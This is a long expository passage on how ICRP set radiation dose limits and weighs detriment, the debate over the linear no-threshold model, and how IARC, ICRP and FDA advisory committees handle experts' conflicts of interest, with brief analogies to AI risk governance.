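ICRP uses the term "detriment" for the total harm from radiation, which includes fatal cancer, non-fatal cancer, severe hereditary disease and the years of life lost to each. It explained in 1990 how it combines them.

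Suppose a dose causes *F* deaths from one type of cancer, and a fraction *k* of all cases of that cancer are fatal. The dose then also causes *F*(1 − *k*)/*k* non-fatal cases. ICRP counts each of these as a fraction *k* of a death, because survivors of more lethal cancers tend to be worse off. A non-fatal skin cancer counts as about 0.01 of a death and a non-fatal leukaemia as about 0.99. The non-fatal cases therefore add *F*(1 − *k*) to the *F* deaths, for a total of *F*(2 − *k*). ICRP then multiplies this total by the years of life lost to the cancer, relative to the average for all the cancers.

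Accounting for years of life lost can change how cancers rank. ICRP estimated that 1 Sv gives a worker a 0.68 per cent chance of fatal lung cancer and a 0.40 per cent chance of fatal leukaemia. But the detriment is 0.64 for lung cancer and 0.83 for leukaemia, because leukaemia tends to occur sooner after exposure and shortens life by about twice as many years as the average fatal cancer.

The table compares the totals from 1990 with those from 2007, in per cent per sievert.

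| Weighted harm | Workers, 1990 | Workers, 2007 | Whole population, 1990 | Whole population, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Hereditary effects | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.6 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

Most of the fall in the total for the whole population comes from a much lower estimate of hereditary disease. ICRP considered the old approximate figure of 5 per cent per sievert for fatal cancer still good enough for setting limits, so it did not treat the new totals as a reason to loosen them.

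Detriment includes several value judgments, although it looks like a scientific quantity. No experiment can show that surviving leukaemia is 99 per cent as bad as dying of it, or that a severe hereditary disease should count as much as a death, as ICRP decided in both 1977 and 1990. ICRP therefore separates estimating harm from judging it less sharply than it would like. But it publishes the weights, so readers who disagree can substitute their own.

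### The 1977 comparison with safe industries

Before 1990, ICRP justified its dose limit for workers by comparing radiation with other dangers at work. It held that radiation work should be no more deadly than work in an industry known for safety, where accidents killed no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 a year.

The limit was then 50 mSv a year, and ICRP assumed that the average worker would receive a tenth of that, or 5 mSv. It estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 1.25 per cent per sievert, with another 0.4 per cent for severe hereditary effects in the first two generations. At 5 mSv, each year of work carried a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 16,000, which compared well with the risk of death in safe industries. ICRP left out non-fatal cancers because it was comparing deaths, and it expected these cancers to be rarer than non-fatal injuries in other safe jobs.

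ICRP's *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting* (1978) found no reason to change the risk estimates, and a 1980 statement reached the same conclusion. Over the next decade, longer follow-up of the bomb survivors and new calculations of their doses raised the estimates. For a worker who received 50 mSv every year, the estimated chance of dying from the exposure rose from 2.9 per cent on the data available in 1977 to 8.6 per cent on the data available in 1990.

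By then ICRP had also lost confidence in the comparison. Industrial safety standards differ between countries and change over time. Accident figures are averages for whole industries, whereas a dose limit applies to each individual. The comparison also counted only deaths, and ICRP saw little reason to think society expects the same standard of safety in every industry.

Still, the old method would probably have led to a similar limit. With the 1990 figure of 4 per cent per sievert, an average dose of 2.5 mSv a year carries a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If the maximum is again ten times the average, the limit comes to 25 mSv, not far from the 20 mSv ICRP chose. The new evidence about cancer therefore seems to have lowered the limit more than the new method did.

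### Judging what is just tolerable

The method that replaced the comparison classifies exposures as unacceptable, tolerable or acceptable. An exposure is unacceptable if ICRP thinks nobody should have to accept it in the normal running of an activity that society could choose to do without. It is tolerable if it is unwelcome but people can reasonably put up with it. It is acceptable if it needs no further improvement because those responsible have already made protection as good as they reasonably can. A dose limit marks the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable.

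To find that boundary, ICRP considered four possible limits (10, 20, 30 and 50 mSv a year) and, for each, described what would happen to a worker who received exactly that dose every year from age 18 to 65.

For the 20 mSv case, the main figure is easy to check by hand. Over 47 years, 20 mSv a year adds up to 940 mSv, or 0.94 Sv. At 4 per cent per sievert, that gives a 3.8 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, compared with ICRP's own figure of 3.6 per cent. The table shows both figures for all four doses.

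| Yearly dose | 10 mSv | 20 mSv | 30 mSv | 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 47 years | 0.47 Sv | 0.94 Sv | 1.41 Sv | 2.35 Sv |
| Chance of fatal cancer, by simple multiplication | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Chance of fatal cancer, ICRP | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Non-fatal cancer, weighted, ICRP | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Hereditary effects, weighted, ICRP | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
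| Total detriment, ICRP | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Average loss of life expectancy at 18, ICRP | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

ICRP's figures are slightly lower because it calculated the risk age by age. The gap widens at higher doses, probably because simple multiplication does not account for a person being able to die only once.

If 1,000 workers each received 20 mSv every year of their careers, about 36 would die of a cancer caused by the radiation, losing 13 years of life on average. Averaged over all 1,000 workers, the loss is about half a year each. Most of the deaths would come late in life, peaking at age 68 or 78, depending on how the risk develops after exposure. At 50 mSv a year, about 86 of the 1,000 would die of these cancers.

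ICRP concluded that 50 mSv a year was probably too high. It thought many people would consider a more than 8 per cent chance of dying from the exposure excessive, even if the death came late in life, especially in occupations that were mostly new and should set an example. It then judged that a worker's lifetime total should not exceed about 1 Sv, and that very few workers should come near it. Spread over a 47-year working life, this is roughly 20 mSv a year.

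ICRP gave reasons for rejecting 50 mSv, but it never explained why a 3.6 per cent chance of death is tolerable and a 5.3 per cent chance is not. It admitted that the approach is "inevitably subjective" and that none of the measures has a natural cut-off. The method does make the choice visible, because a reader who thinks that 20 mSv is too high or too low can see the expected deaths and years of life lost under the alternatives.

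ICRP then had to decide how to express the limit. A lifetime limit of 1 Sv would have matched the reasoning best, but ICRP foresaw problems with people who do radiation work for only part of their careers, and with the future employment of anyone who had used up the allowance. An employer might also let doses build up early, expecting lower ones later that do not always follow. A strict yearly limit avoids those problems but is inflexible. ICRP settled on 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

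Tolerability also depends on circumstances. ICRP noted that a dose it would call unacceptable in a factory might be tolerable on a space mission if the only way to reduce it were to cancel the mission. It also accepted that different societies might judge the same risks differently, but it preferred that they set stricter planning targets for particular kinds of work rather than different dose limits.

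Some specialists have doubted that ICRP should be making this choice. After a discussion in April 2000, a committee of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, formed an expert group to examine the system. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the group believed that the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable "is not a scientific question". It thought ICRP relied too heavily on science to explain its limits and should justify them by social judgment and international agreement. It also pointed out that a limit based on which other risks people accept would have to change when their attitudes did.

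The group was right about the boundary, but its complaint only partly fits the 1990 text, in which ICRP says repeatedly that choosing a limit involves social judgments. The objection is stronger when applied to who made those judgments. Nearly all of them were radiation specialists, and their training did not make them better than the workers themselves at judging what workers should tolerate.

### The limit for the public

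Members of the public, unlike radiation workers, haven't chosen a job that exposes them to radiation, and some of them are children. ICRP found the consequences of exposure as easy to calculate for the public as for workers, but said it was much harder to judge when those consequences became unacceptable.

ICRP looked at yearly doses between 1 and 5 mSv over a lifetime. At 1 mSv a year for 70 years, a person accumulates 70 mSv, which at 5 per cent per sievert means a 0.35 per cent chance of fatal cancer, or roughly 1 in 300. At 5 mSv a year, the chance is five times as high. ICRP thought such figures supported a limit not much above 1 mSv a year. But it also noted that even 5 mSv a year would barely change a person's chance of dying at any given age.

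So ICRP added a comparison with natural radiation. Everyone receives radiation from rocks, from space and from their own bodies. This comes to about 1 mSv a year, excluding radon, a radioactive gas whose concentration varies greatly from house to house. In some places, such as those at high altitude, the dose is at least twice as large. People do not regard moving to a mountain town as an unacceptable risk. An artificial dose as large as these natural differences could therefore hardly be called unacceptable, so ICRP settled on a limit of 1 mSv a year.

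The comparison is easy to understand, but it does not show that the dose is harmless. ICRP acknowledged this, noting that natural radiation may also do harm. The argument also assumes that people should judge a risk a company imposes on them the same way they judge the risk from natural radiation, which many would dispute.

In special circumstances, the dose in a single year can exceed the 1 mSv limit, provided the average over five years does not. ICRP previously allowed averaging over a lifetime, but came to regard this as too lax.

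### What a dose limit does not do

In 1990 ICRP complained that its limits were widely misread as the line between safe and dangerous doses, and that regulators and managers relied on them to keep doses down. Doses are reduced mainly through a separate requirement to keep them as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. By ICRP's account, this requirement had already reduced doses so much that the limits seldom restricted them.

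ICRP advised that a breach of the limit should lead to a thorough examination of the workplace, usually by the regulator, and not to restrictions or penalties for the worker who received the dose. It also accepted that regulators might need higher temporary limits for existing plants, which cannot always adapt quickly.

The limits also do not cover accidents that might happen. For these, ICRP considered limiting the probability of death, calculated by multiplying the probability of an accident by the probability that the resulting dose kills. But nobody can observe the probability of a rare accident, so engineers have to infer it from imagined sequences of failures. They are usually much less certain about this probability than about the effects of the dose.

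ICRP also warned against relying on the expected number of deaths. A certainty of one death and a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths have the same expected number, but the second leads to either no deaths or 100. In 1990 ICRP decided it was not ready to recommend a yearly limit on such risks to individuals. This part of its work is closer to the AI problem than its yearly dose limit is, because the harms that worry AI developers are mostly events that may never happen.

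### The lens of the eye

New evidence contradicted ICRP's dose limit for the lens of the eye. Radiation can cloud the lens, which is known as a cataract. ICRP has long classed cataracts as a tissue reaction, so the limit was meant to keep workers' doses below the threshold for causing them.

In 1977 ICRP believed that the lens of the eye could receive 15 Sv over a working life without clouding that interfered with sight. A worker exposed at its limit of 300 mSv a year would reach that total in 50 years. By 1980, Committee 1 had reviewed the human data again and concluded that 15 Sv might cause slight clouding, which could get worse without further exposure and eventually impair vision. ICRP halved the limit to 150 mSv a year, although it thought its other limits already made a lifetime dose of 15 Sv very unlikely. It kept the 150 mSv limit in 1990.

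ICRP made the larger change in April 2011. Newer studies, including some of bomb survivors and Chernobyl cleanup workers, had followed people for longer and found cataracts at much lower doses. ICRP reduced its estimate of the threshold to 0.5 gray (0.5 Sv for X-rays), a tenth of its earlier estimate for a single brief exposure. It also cut the limit for workers from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv.

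A task group had been working on tissue reactions since 2005, and its full report, Publication 118, appeared in 2012. In the report's tables, ICRP criticises each of the earlier cataract studies so that readers can check the basis for the change.

It is reassuring that ICRP admitted the limit was badly wrong and cut it by a factor of more than seven, but the old limit had stood for 31 years. The studies were more at fault than ICRP's procedure, because they had ended before many cataracts had time to form. Even annual reviews of the literature could not have found the effect until researchers had followed people for longer.

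The new limit also does not keep everyone below the new threshold. A worker who received 20 mSv to the eye every year would reach 0.5 Sv after 25 years, with much of a career left. ICRP defines the threshold as the dose at which about 1 per cent of people develop the condition, so the risk at that dose is small but not zero. The limit gives good protection mainly because few workers receive the maximum year after year.

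### The case against the linear model

The most persistent scientific argument about ICRP's system is over the linear no-threshold model. In 2021, as ICRP prepared to revise its recommendations, the International Radiation Protection Association asked its member societies for their views, and several criticised the model.

Their priorities appear together in a collection that opens with Cantone, Magnoni and Osimani's *Feedback from the Italian Association of Radiological Protection (AIRP)*. In that collection, the Australasian Radiation Protection Society proposed a threshold somewhere between 1 and 5 mSv, below which regulators would not regulate planned exposures. It argued that a growing body of molecular biology does not support the model, and that nobody can measure the risk at such doses. It also argued that the profession should not tell people that any dose, however small, may cause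 cancer.

Brant Ulsh, writing for the Health Physics Society in the United States, went further and argued that there may be no risk at all near natural background levels. He also blamed the model for exaggerated fear, which he held responsible for the mental illness that followed the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Australasian society had said in its earlier comments that the evacuation at Fukushima did more immediate damage to health than the radiation would have done over time.

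Ulsh also cited advice from the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation not to multiply very small doses by very large populations. For example, if 100 million people each receive an extra 0.01 mSv, the model predicts 50 deaths. A newspaper could report those deaths as a forecast, even though no study could detect them among the millions of cancer deaths that would occur anyway, and they may not occur at all.

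ICRP's defenders can answer that an effect too small to detect may still exist. A threshold is also an assumption, since the data at 1 mSv cannot confirm either a threshold or a straight line. Wrongly assuming a straight line makes people spend money on unnecessary protection, while wrongly assuming a threshold would cause some people to get cancer from doses that regulators ignored.

ICRP points out that the straight line also has a practical use. It lets regulators deal with each source of radiation separately, because each unit of dose adds the same risk whatever a person has already received. With a threshold, the risk from one source would depend on the dose from the others. Five sources that each gave someone 2 mSv a year would all fall below a threshold of 5 mSv, but the person's total would be 10 mSv.

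Not every society wanted ICRP to drop the model. In *Feedback on the paper "Keeping the ICRP Recommendations Fit for Purpose"*, Cantone, Magnoni and Osimani called it a very good, easy and familiar approach in practice, and wanted ICRP to weigh the likely benefits of any replacement against the difficulty of switching.

Part of the dispute is about policy more than biology. A government can accept the linear model and still decide that some risks are too small to regulate. ICRP already lets regulators exempt a source when controlling it would take too much effort for the risk involved. Doses of 0.01 mSv a year have been internationally accepted as trivial for decades, although Nuclear Engineering International reported that the public has often refused to accept releases of radioactive material that stay below that level. The Australasian proposal would raise the level by a factor of 100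 to 500, which at the upper end would exempt doses five times ICRP's limit for the public.

The critics' argument is strongest where officials do real harm to avoid tiny doses, as in a prolonged evacuation. ICRP agrees with them in principle, since it advises against using dose limits to decide whether to intervene after an accident and asks that any intervention do more good than harm. The argument is much weaker for raising the limit for workers. Someone who receives 20 mSv every year accumulates nearly 1 Sv over a career, and cancer clearly increased among atomic bomb survivors who received doses of that size. Slow exposure may reduce the risk, but ICRP has already halved its risk estimate for that reason.

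In the United States the dispute has moved from professional societies into government. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider its reliance on the linear model and on the rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The order called both flawed and told the commission to consider fixed limits instead. It set deadlines of February 2026 for proposed rules and November 2026 for final ones.

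The order does not bind ICRP, whose advice the United States had never fully followed. The US limit for workers remained at 50 mSv a year after ICRP recommended 20. If the commission dropped the linear model, it would still have to make a value judgment about how much risk to allow above whatever threshold it chose. It would also have to find that threshold in data that both sides agree are inconclusive.

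### The revision of the general recommendations

ICRP began revising its 2007 recommendations in 2021 with a discussion paper, *Keeping the ICRP Recommendations Fit for Purpose*. ICRP presented the work at a symposium that November, and the professional societies prepared further comments for another symposium in November 2022. The 2007 recommendations remain in use during the revision.

The paper mostly proposed ways to measure and classify harm more accurately. It acknowledged that the risk becomes more uncertain as the dose falls, but did not propose abandoning the linear model.

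One option is to calculate detriment separately for men and women and for different age groups. This would make better use of the evidence, since the sensitivity of some tissues, notably the breast, differs between these groups. But Cantone and colleagues worried that it could lead to different dose limits for different groups of workers, and so to discrimination, a problem ICRP has been avoiding by using averages.

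Another is to reconsider the two categories of harm, because cataracts and circulatory diseases may not fit neatly into either. ICRP had also drawn attention to possible circulatory effects at doses to the heart or brain as low as 0.5 gray, which some complex medical procedures can reach. Moving such diseases into the category with no threshold would probably add them to detriment, which would raise the estimated harm from a given dose.

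ICRP also intends to change the limits for single organs, such as the eye and skin, from sieverts to grays, the unit for the energy that tissue absorbs. It would keep the sievert for the whole-body risk of cancer and hereditary disease. ICRP has said that the current organ limits can remain in use until it issues new general recommendations.

The same change might remove a number that never had much basis. In 1990 ICRP set the public's limit for the lens of the eye at 15 mSv a year by dividing the workers' limit of 150 by ten, a factor it openly called arbitrary. When it cut the workers' limit to 20 in 2011, it left the public's at 15, so the workers' limit went from ten times the public's to only a third higher. The 2021 paper suggested one limit of 20 mSv for everyone, on the grounds that the evidence may not support two. Cantone and colleagues asked why the single limit should not be 15.

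In the same consultation, the Nordic Society for Radiation Protection made a broader request. It asked ICRP to explain the basis for its dose limits, particularly those for the whole body, and to quantify the uncertainty in its risk estimates. The 1990 recommendations discuss the limits at length but don't explain why 20 mSv is tolerable and 30 mSv is not. ICRP could report the uncertainties more fully in a new edition, but it would still have to choose a number.

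## Who may sit on the panel and how conflicts of interest are handled

An IARC Working Group must judge whether it has "reasonable confidence" that an agent causes cancer, and ICRP had to judge that workers could tolerate 20 mSv a year. No formula settles either question, so the answer depends partly on who sits on the panel. Both bodies want experts, but the people who know most about a chemical or a nuclear plant have often worked for the companies that make or run it.

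### Conflict of interest, bias and opinion

A conflict of interest exists when someone who is supposed to give an impartial judgment also stands to gain or lose from it. Suppose a concert hall hires an engineer to find out whether a loudspeaker exceeds 110 decibels. If she owns shares in the company that makes it, she has a conflict of interest, even if she measures and reports the level accurately. The conflict comes from her shareholding, so the hall can check for it before she starts.

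Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. A conflict of interest is a reason to expect bias but doesn't prove it, and people without a conflict can be biased too. For example, an engineer with no financial interest in a loudspeaker might always stand too far away when measuring its volume, and so report readings that are too low. Nobody would notice without comparing many of her readings with other people's.

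An engineer who measured the same loudspeaker last year and published a figure of 112 decibels may have no money at stake, but she might be embarrassed to get 108 this time. Another engineer may have told a newspaper that the hall should ban loud concerts. She may still measure accurately, and her public position may be based on earlier measurements.

Most conflict-of-interest rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than pride or conviction, but someone still has to decide how much money matters. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a 2006 review, noted that few organisations say explicitly when a financial tie amounts to a conflict. Two US research funders had set disclosure thresholds of 10,000 dollars in annual income from a company or 5 per cent of its equity.

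### What IARC asks people to declare

Everyone who might attend an IARC meeting, including IARC's own staff, must complete WHO's Declaration of Interests form before IARC invites them. The form covers financial interests, employment and consulting, including fees for appearing as an expert witness. It also covers research funding, whether it goes to the person or their institution, and non-financial interests, such as public statements and positions on the subject of the meeting.

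IARC then decides whether any of these interests is a conflict that should limit the person's role. The Preamble sets no monetary threshold for this decision, so IARC can treat a small fee from the maker of the agent more seriously than a large one from an unrelated company. But experts whom IARC rejects, and critics who think it should have rejected someone, have no figure to cite.

IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their declared interests two months before the meeting, partly so that outsiders can report undeclared conflicts. A rival company, a campaign group or a former colleague may know about a consulting contract that IARC's staff would miss.

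Participants update their forms when the meeting opens, and IARC reviews them again. It tells everyone at the meeting about interests related to the subject and later prints them in the volume. Working Group members should also avoid consulting or other paid work related to the agents until the volume appears, and should not use inside information. In June 2024, for example, members of the group on talc knew talc's classification before the public did, and an investor might have paid to learn it.

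Publishing the names so early makes it easier for lobbyists to contact panel members. IARC therefore forbids observers and outside parties to contact other participants before the meeting, or to lobby them at any time. It posts a notice discouraging such contact and asks participants to report it. IARC has little power over a company that ignores the rule, so enforcement depends mostly on members being willing to report contact.

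### Who may do what at an IARC meeting

The Preamble allows five categories of participant, with different rights.

| Participant | Drafts text | Joins discussions | Takes part in the evaluation | May chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited Specialist | Only on exposure | Yes | No | No |
| Representative of a health agency | No | When the chairs allow it | No | No |
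| Observer | No | When the chairs allow it | No | No |
| IARC staff | When the chairs ask | Yes | Only to explain the Preamble | No |

IARC chooses Working Group members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and tries to include people with different scientific approaches and views. It finds most of them by searching the literature for researchers who have published on the agent under review. Since 2006 it has also accepted nominations from the public. Members serve as individuals, so a scientist from a government laboratory doesn't speak for that government. IARC proposes one member as chair, and the group can endorse that choice or suggest someone else.

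IARC admits a limited number of observers with relevant scientific credentials, for example from trade associations or environmental groups. It tries to balance their perspectives, and they agree not to try to influence the meeting.

An Invited Specialist is an expert whose conflict of interest rules out membership but whose knowledge the Working Group needs. IARC might, for example, invite a company's industrial hygienist because nobody else knows how the company measured dust in its factories in the 1970s. The hygienist could answer questions throughout the meeting, but could neither draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data nor help choose a grade or class.

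The Invited Specialist role mostly separates information from judgment. But these specialists can draft text on exposure, which affects how far the group trusts a study of factory workers. A specialist who persuaded the group that the old dust measurements were poor might lead it to give that study less weight, without discussing cancer. To guard against this, Working Group members review the text, and everyone knows whose employer has an interest in the outcome.

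IARC has a different rule for members who have published on the agent. Someone unconnected with a study must write or review its summary, and someone unconnected must also lead the discussion of it, first in the subgroup and then in the whole Working Group. Members who wrote the study can still join that discussion and help grade the stream of evidence that includes it.

Banning researchers altogether from panels that review their own studies would be difficult because IARC looks for people who have published on the agent. If few laboratories have studied an agent, a ban might exclude most of the people who understand the experiments.

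### How ICRP chooses its members and raises money

ICRP elects the members of its Main Commission and committees, but selects task group members for particular projects. In its annual report for 2025, ICRP (2026) describes them all as independent experts who join by invitation. In 2022 ICRP also publicly invited people to express interest in joining new task groups. It fills some secretariat posts with experts seconded from other organisations.

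ICRP has little money for its size. In the years covered by the annual report, its total income ranged from about 1.0 to 1.3 million Canadian dollars a year. It had 430 active members in 2025, including mentees, so even the highest annual income comes to only about 3,000 dollars per member. Roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the income came from contributors, including governments, industry, agencies, foundations and individuals, and most of the rest was royalties.

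Outside organisations that have formal relations with ICRP, such as WHO, advise its Main Commission and attend committee meetings. ICRP can also invite people from these organisations to review drafts or join task groups. In September 2025 it held a workshop jointly with the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry.

In a statement on the war in Ukraine, ICRP (2022) said that its Code of Ethics emphasises its commitment to public benefit and independence. It also said that, for the time being, it would not accept money from Russian or Belarusian institutions or give financial support to people they employed. The decision was a response to the war and the resulting sanctions, but it shows that ICRP can refuse money from a particular source.

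ICRP publishes less than IARC about its experts' interests. IARC publishes a summary of interests before each meeting, while ICRP's annual report lists each committee member's name and country but no declared interests. However, ICRP posts all its draft reports for public consultation, whereas IARC does not release its working drafts.

Some critics object to the other jobs that ICRP's experts hold. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC, 2019), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, commented on a draft about nuclear accidents. It pointed out that the task group's chairman, Michiaki Kai, sat on Japan's Radiation Council, and that the vice-chairman, Toshimitsu Honma, worked for the country's nuclear regulator. CNIC saw a conflict of interest because both men were advising authorities they belonged to.

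This can matter even if neither man gained financially. A regulator might prefer advice it could easily follow or that made its past decisions look reasonable. But a task group with no regulatory experience might write advice that nobody could apply. ICRP's current chair, Werner Rühm, also works for Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection, so the overlap is not unique to Japan. IARC has less reason to worry about this overlap because its Working Groups make no policy recommendations, though their members may also work for governments.

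### The Japanese utilities and ICRP's travel costs

In 2012, an inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear disaster set up by Japan's parliament revealed that Japanese electricity companies had paid for ICRP members' trips to meetings abroad. The disclosure was a single sentence in a 600-page report. Hisako Sakiyama, a medical doctor on the inquiry, pointed it out to a reporter, and the Associated Press published the story as *Japan scientists took utility money* (2012).

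The Federation of Electric Power Companies of Japan provided the money through another radiation organisation. Ohtsura Niwa, then the only Japanese member of ICRP's Main Commission, confirmed that the industry paid for flights and hotels, and for overseas members' visits to Japan. He denied that this influenced his science. He said the costs added up, that he had also spent his own money on ICRP projects, and that members flew economy except on very long flights.

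According to the Associated Press, the inquiry also found that utilities had repeatedly pressed Japanese ICRP members for lenient radiation standards, from as early as 2007. In the federation's internal records, officials rejoiced that statements from ICRP's Japanese members reflected their views. Some of the eight Japanese members said that low doses were harmless or carried negligible risk, contrary to ICRP's official position. One of them, Kazuo Sakai, had worked from 1999 to 2006 at a research institute funded by the utilities. He said he had made clear before taking the job that pressure would not influence his science.

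In an article published by CNIC, a member of the inquiry wrote that the same federation had also pressured Japan's nuclear regulators into regulating less strictly.

The Associated Press printed Niwa's defence but no official reply from ICRP about the payments. It reported that ICRP takes no stand on any nation's policy and that funding arrangements for members vary by country. Ten years later, in 2022, ICRP said that an important part of its regular budget supports the cost of members' meetings, but it did not address the Japanese case in that statement.

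The inquiry's findings are good evidence that the utilities tried to influence ICRP's experts and were pleased with what some of them said, but much weaker evidence that the money changed anyone's mind. The utilities may have supported scientists who already agreed with them, and researchers can't know what those scientists would have concluded without the trips. ICRP as a whole also acted against the industry's apparent wishes in those years. It kept the linear no-threshold model and, in April 2011, sharply cut the dose limit for the lens of the eye.

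The larger danger may have been in Japan. ICRP's Japanese members also sat on the government panels that set radiation policy after the accident, when officials were deciding whether families should evacuate and whether children could play outside. Sakiyama feared that lenient standards would spare the companies the cost of evacuations. These members had far more influence on a small national panel than on ICRP, where colleagues from other countries could outvote them.

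Niwa may have been sincere, but his word does not settle the question. The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) described a study of doctors who attended two symposia on new drugs with all expenses paid. Of the doctors interviewed, 85 per cent said such invitations would not affect their prescribing. The doctors' prescriptions for those drugs then nearly tripled, a far larger increase than the national one. In another study, 5 per cent of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists.

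Studies of doctors who prescribed drugs after sponsored weekends give a panel good reason not to rely on members' own assurances that money doesn't affect them, though prescribing a drug is somewhat different from reviewing evidence with colleagues. The doctors had also just heard talks about the drugs, and some may have learned something from them.

### Whether financial ties change votes

IARC publishes the joint verdict of a Working Group, which does not show how each member judged the evidence. Advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record how each member votes on questions such as whether the FDA should approve a new drug, and the agency then makes the decision. Committee members disclose their financial interests, so researchers can compare the votes of members who have ties to drug companies with those of members who don't.

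Pham-Kanter (2014) did this for 1,379 committee members, who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She modelled how members' financial ties related to the odds of a vote in favour of the sponsor, the company seeking approval. The table compares members who had each kind of tie with members who had none.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest in the sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 |
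| Financial interests in the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Overall, members had a 52 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor, so the odds were 52 to 48, or 1.08. Multiplying by 1.49 gives 1.61, or a 62 per cent chance. The New York Times reported the study's own estimate as 63 per cent. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the same calculation gives 84 per cent, which matches the study's estimate.

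The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if ties were unrelated to voting. It is 3 in 100 for ties to the sponsor alone and nearly 1 in 2 for ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The study therefore found no reliable sign of bias in the second group, though it could have missed a small bias.

The Milbank Quarterly's press release about the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), reports that members who owned part of only the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favor. But members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to do so than members with no ties.

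The striking figure for advisory boards comes from a small group. About 13 per cent of participants at a typical meeting had a financial interest, and about 14 per cent of those interests involved an advisory board or steering committee, which suggests fewer than 300 of the nearly 16,000 votes. The ties were also not assigned at random. A company may choose advisers who already like its drug, in which case the board seat did not cause their opinion.

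Other studies make the link look weaker. According to the press release, a study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship between ties and votes. Using the FDA's narrow measure of a conflict, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak tendency for members with conflicts to vote for approval. With a broader measure, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval, so the effect is a shaky basis for a rule.

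*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of 18 studies by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, also found mixed evidence about members' votes, but much more consistent evidence about members of the public who speak at the meetings. A quarter of these speakers disclosed financial conflicts, and the odds of favourable testimony were 3 to 6.1 times as high for them as for other speakers. Again, companies may seek out people who already support a drug. Either way, the committee hears slanted testimony, which helps to explain why IARC limits when observers may speak.

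A conflict of interest can affect a person's vote without changing the committee's decision. On a committee of 12, 13 per cent is one or two people. If each of two people has a 63 per cent chance of voting for the sponsor instead of 52 per cent, the expected number of favourable votes rises by only 0.22. In 2006 Peter Lurie, of the consumer group Public Citizen, and his colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any of 76 meetings. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

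Lurie thought this missed the point. The Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that 28 per cent of members in his study had disclosed a financial conflict, but only 1 per cent had recused themselves. He objected to allowing conflicts up to the point where they would change the result, and said nobody would tolerate that in a jury. His argument is partly about trust, which a panel can lose even if its verdict is correct.

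Vote counts also apply poorly to IARC and ICRP, where members reach agreement by discussion. A member with a conflict has one vote on an FDA committee, but in an IARC subgroup of perhaps seven people, such a member could draft the summary of an important study and spend a week arguing for it. The other members might be persuaded, or they might know about the conflict and discount everything that member said. The FDA studies can't show which is more likely.

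The finding about competitors probably doesn't carry over to IARC either. Approval of one company's drug may hurt its rivals, so ties to several companies can pull a member in different directions. But if IARC puts acrylonitrile in Group 1, every company that makes it suffers, so ties to five manufacturers would all give an expert reason to resist the classification. The Japanese utilities likewise shared an interest in lenient radiation standards. A panel judging one developer's AI model would be closer to the drug case, although AI companies also share an interest in light regulation.

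These studies support treating an expert's tie to the maker of the product under review as a serious warning, particularly if the expert advises only that company. They do not show that experts with such ties usually give biased verdicts. The case for IARC's stricter rule depends on how many qualified experts without ties are available and how much public confidence the panel needs.

### Lost expertise and careers at stake

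Chemical manufacturers object that excluding their scientists deprives a panel of some of its best expertise. A company that has made a chemical for 40 years may have measured its workers' exposure, tested the chemical on animals and learned which impurities it contains, while a university toxicologist may have studied it only once.

Some evidence for this comes from the FDA. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of the study that used two measures of conflict, found that average expertise fell sharply after an Act of Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. Votes for approval also rose, which the Act's supporters presumably did not intend. If less expert members are easier to persuade, excluding members with financial ties to industry could help industry.

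IARC addresses this objection by allowing Invited Specialists to contribute knowledge without taking part in the evaluation. Companies can also publish their data in time for the Working Group to read them, or apply to send an observer. These measures mostly resolve the objection when the panel lacks facts, but not when it lacks judgment, such as knowing from long experience which tumours in a strain of rat tend to appear by chance. An Invited Specialist can explain that to the members, but they still have to decide how far to believe it.

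The FDA is more permissive. It can exclude a member with a financial conflict, or grant a waiver if the interest is small enough or it needs the member's expertise badly enough. It has a similar procedure for members who have no direct financial conflict but might not appear impartial, for instance because of a close relationship with someone involved. If the FDA grants a financial waiver, it must publish the nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

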